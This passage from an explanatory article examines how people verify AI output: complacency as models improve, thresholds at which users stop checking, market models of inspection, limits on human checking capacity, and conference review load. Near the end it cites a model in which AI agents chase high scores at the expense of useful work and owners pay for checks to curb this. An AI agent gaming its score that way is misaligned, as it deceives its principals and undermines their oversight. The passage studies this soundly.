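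Most of the answers that people check at home have no equivalent automated check. A program can confirm that a date is possible, but not that an app has read the right date from a letter. If the user photographs a medicine's barcode, software could look it up and independently check the app's reading of the name, but this would not confirm the dose that a pharmacist had printed on a separate label.

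### Will people stay alert?

If errors become rarer, people may become less careful. *Verified, not generated* cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey showing that people miss more of an aid's errors as it appears more reliable. This doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and a user catches 80% of its errors, leaving unnoticed errors in 2% of all answers. If a new model is wrong 2% of the time and the user catches half of its errors, that share falls to 1%. If the user stops checking altogether, it returns to 2%, but the user saves all the checking time.

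The outcome is worse if a small improvement leads people to stop checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models how workers choose how much to hand over to AI and how thoroughly to check it. In the model, a slight change in the worker's or the AI's ability can make the worker switch abruptly from checking the output to accepting it unchecked.

This could happen in the earlier example of the shirt, where checking was worthwhile only if the app was wrong more than about 22% of the time. With an error rate of 23%, the user checks every answer. The check finds 90% of errors, so the user misses 2.3 errors per 100 answers. If the rate falls to 21%, the user stops checking and misses all 21. The user is slightly better off because they no longer spend time on checks. But if the errors harm somebody else, such as a client, that person is much worse off with the better model.

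*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) applies similar reasoning to buyers. In its model, inspecting work is worthwhile only if

g × Δq ≥ c

where

- g is the buyer's ability to tell careful work from quick AI work;
- Δq is the difference in quality between them;
- c is the cost of inspecting.

Suppose a careful report is worth $100, a quick AI report is worth $60, and the buyer's ability is 0.5. An inspection that costs $15 has a benefit of $20, so the buyer inspects. If AI improves until its report is worth $80, the benefit falls to $10 and the buyer stops inspecting. If half the reports are careful, the buyer will then pay $90, the average value, for any report. A writer who needs $95 to do careful work can no longer afford to do it.

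The model assumes that buyers can't tell the reports apart in any easier way. In practice, a writer's reputation or a named checker might be enough, as it was for the economics students. The argument therefore applies best to anonymous work, such as articles from an unfamiliar website.

### When there is more output than people can check

AI agents can create more work to check even while they make errors less often. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2% but an agent produces ten times as many documents, the total number of errors doubles. People might check a reliable agent less, but *The Novelty Bottleneck* points out that learning how far to trust an agent requires checking its work.

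Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simple formula for the share of output that people and software can check:

m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κ × G)

where

- m is the share of checking that software can do;
- V is the human time available for checking;
- κ is the human time needed per item that software can't check;
- G is the number of items.

Suppose software can check 20% of AI output and people have time to check half of the rest, so that 60% is checked in total. If the output doubles and people have no more time, the share checked falls to 40%. If software could do all the checking, the share would stay at 100%.

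The main assumption is that people's time for checking doesn't grow with AI output, but Gan's own example shows that institutions can sometimes increase that time. Papers under review at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large AI conference, rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, but each still received about four reviews. This was partly because, from 2025, the conference required every paper to have an author registered as a reviewer.

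The reviews may have become less thorough, though. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' average confidence in their judgements fell slightly between 2019 and 2026, mostly by 2023. Gan warns that these changes don't show what AI caused. About half of the papers made claims that software could in principle check by rerunning code, but the conference doesn't do that, so m was close to zero.

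Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, go further and argue that people's capacity to check AI output will limit economic growth. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Their model compares two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result is

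w × t ÷ S

where

- w is the checker's wage;
- t is how long it takes to find out whether the result was right;
- S is the checker's experience.

A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show up. More experienced people check faster, but each check costs more if their pay rises proportionally more than their speed. Someone who checks twice as fast for three times the wage would cost 50% more per check.

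The conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that total human time is fixed and that only AI work people have time to check contributes to useful output. The rest counts as waste and hidden risk. But unchecked work isn't worthless if most of it is right. Someone who accepts 1,000 answers from a model that is wrong 2% of the time still gets 980 correct ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the other 20 cause.

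Catalini and colleagues also count a check as automated work once software can do it. This defines human checking as whatever remains hard to automate, so the bottleneck is partly built into the model. The bottleneck could still become a serious problem, but the model alone can't show how much checking will be left for people to do.

People often learn to recognise errors by doing routine work, and Catalini and colleagues argue that automating this work will leave fewer people with the experience to check AI. Gan includes the same effect in his model, but says nobody has tested it yet because it would take years to appear. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini recommends building checking into AI systems and investing in tools that monitor their output, so that checking doesn't become a bottleneck.

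Companies don't necessarily buy too little checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models business owners who can pay for checks that stop AI agents from pursuing a high score at the expense of useful work. In the model, adding more checking to existing spending doesn't always make the economy better off, but moving a little money from expanding AI systems to checking does. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that checking makes agents do more useful work.

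All of these models concern employers, markets or professional work. A blind person who uses an app to read the post is in a different situation, because a better app doesn't increase the number of letters they receive. If the app misreads fewer letters, or the user can check each one faster, the total work falls.
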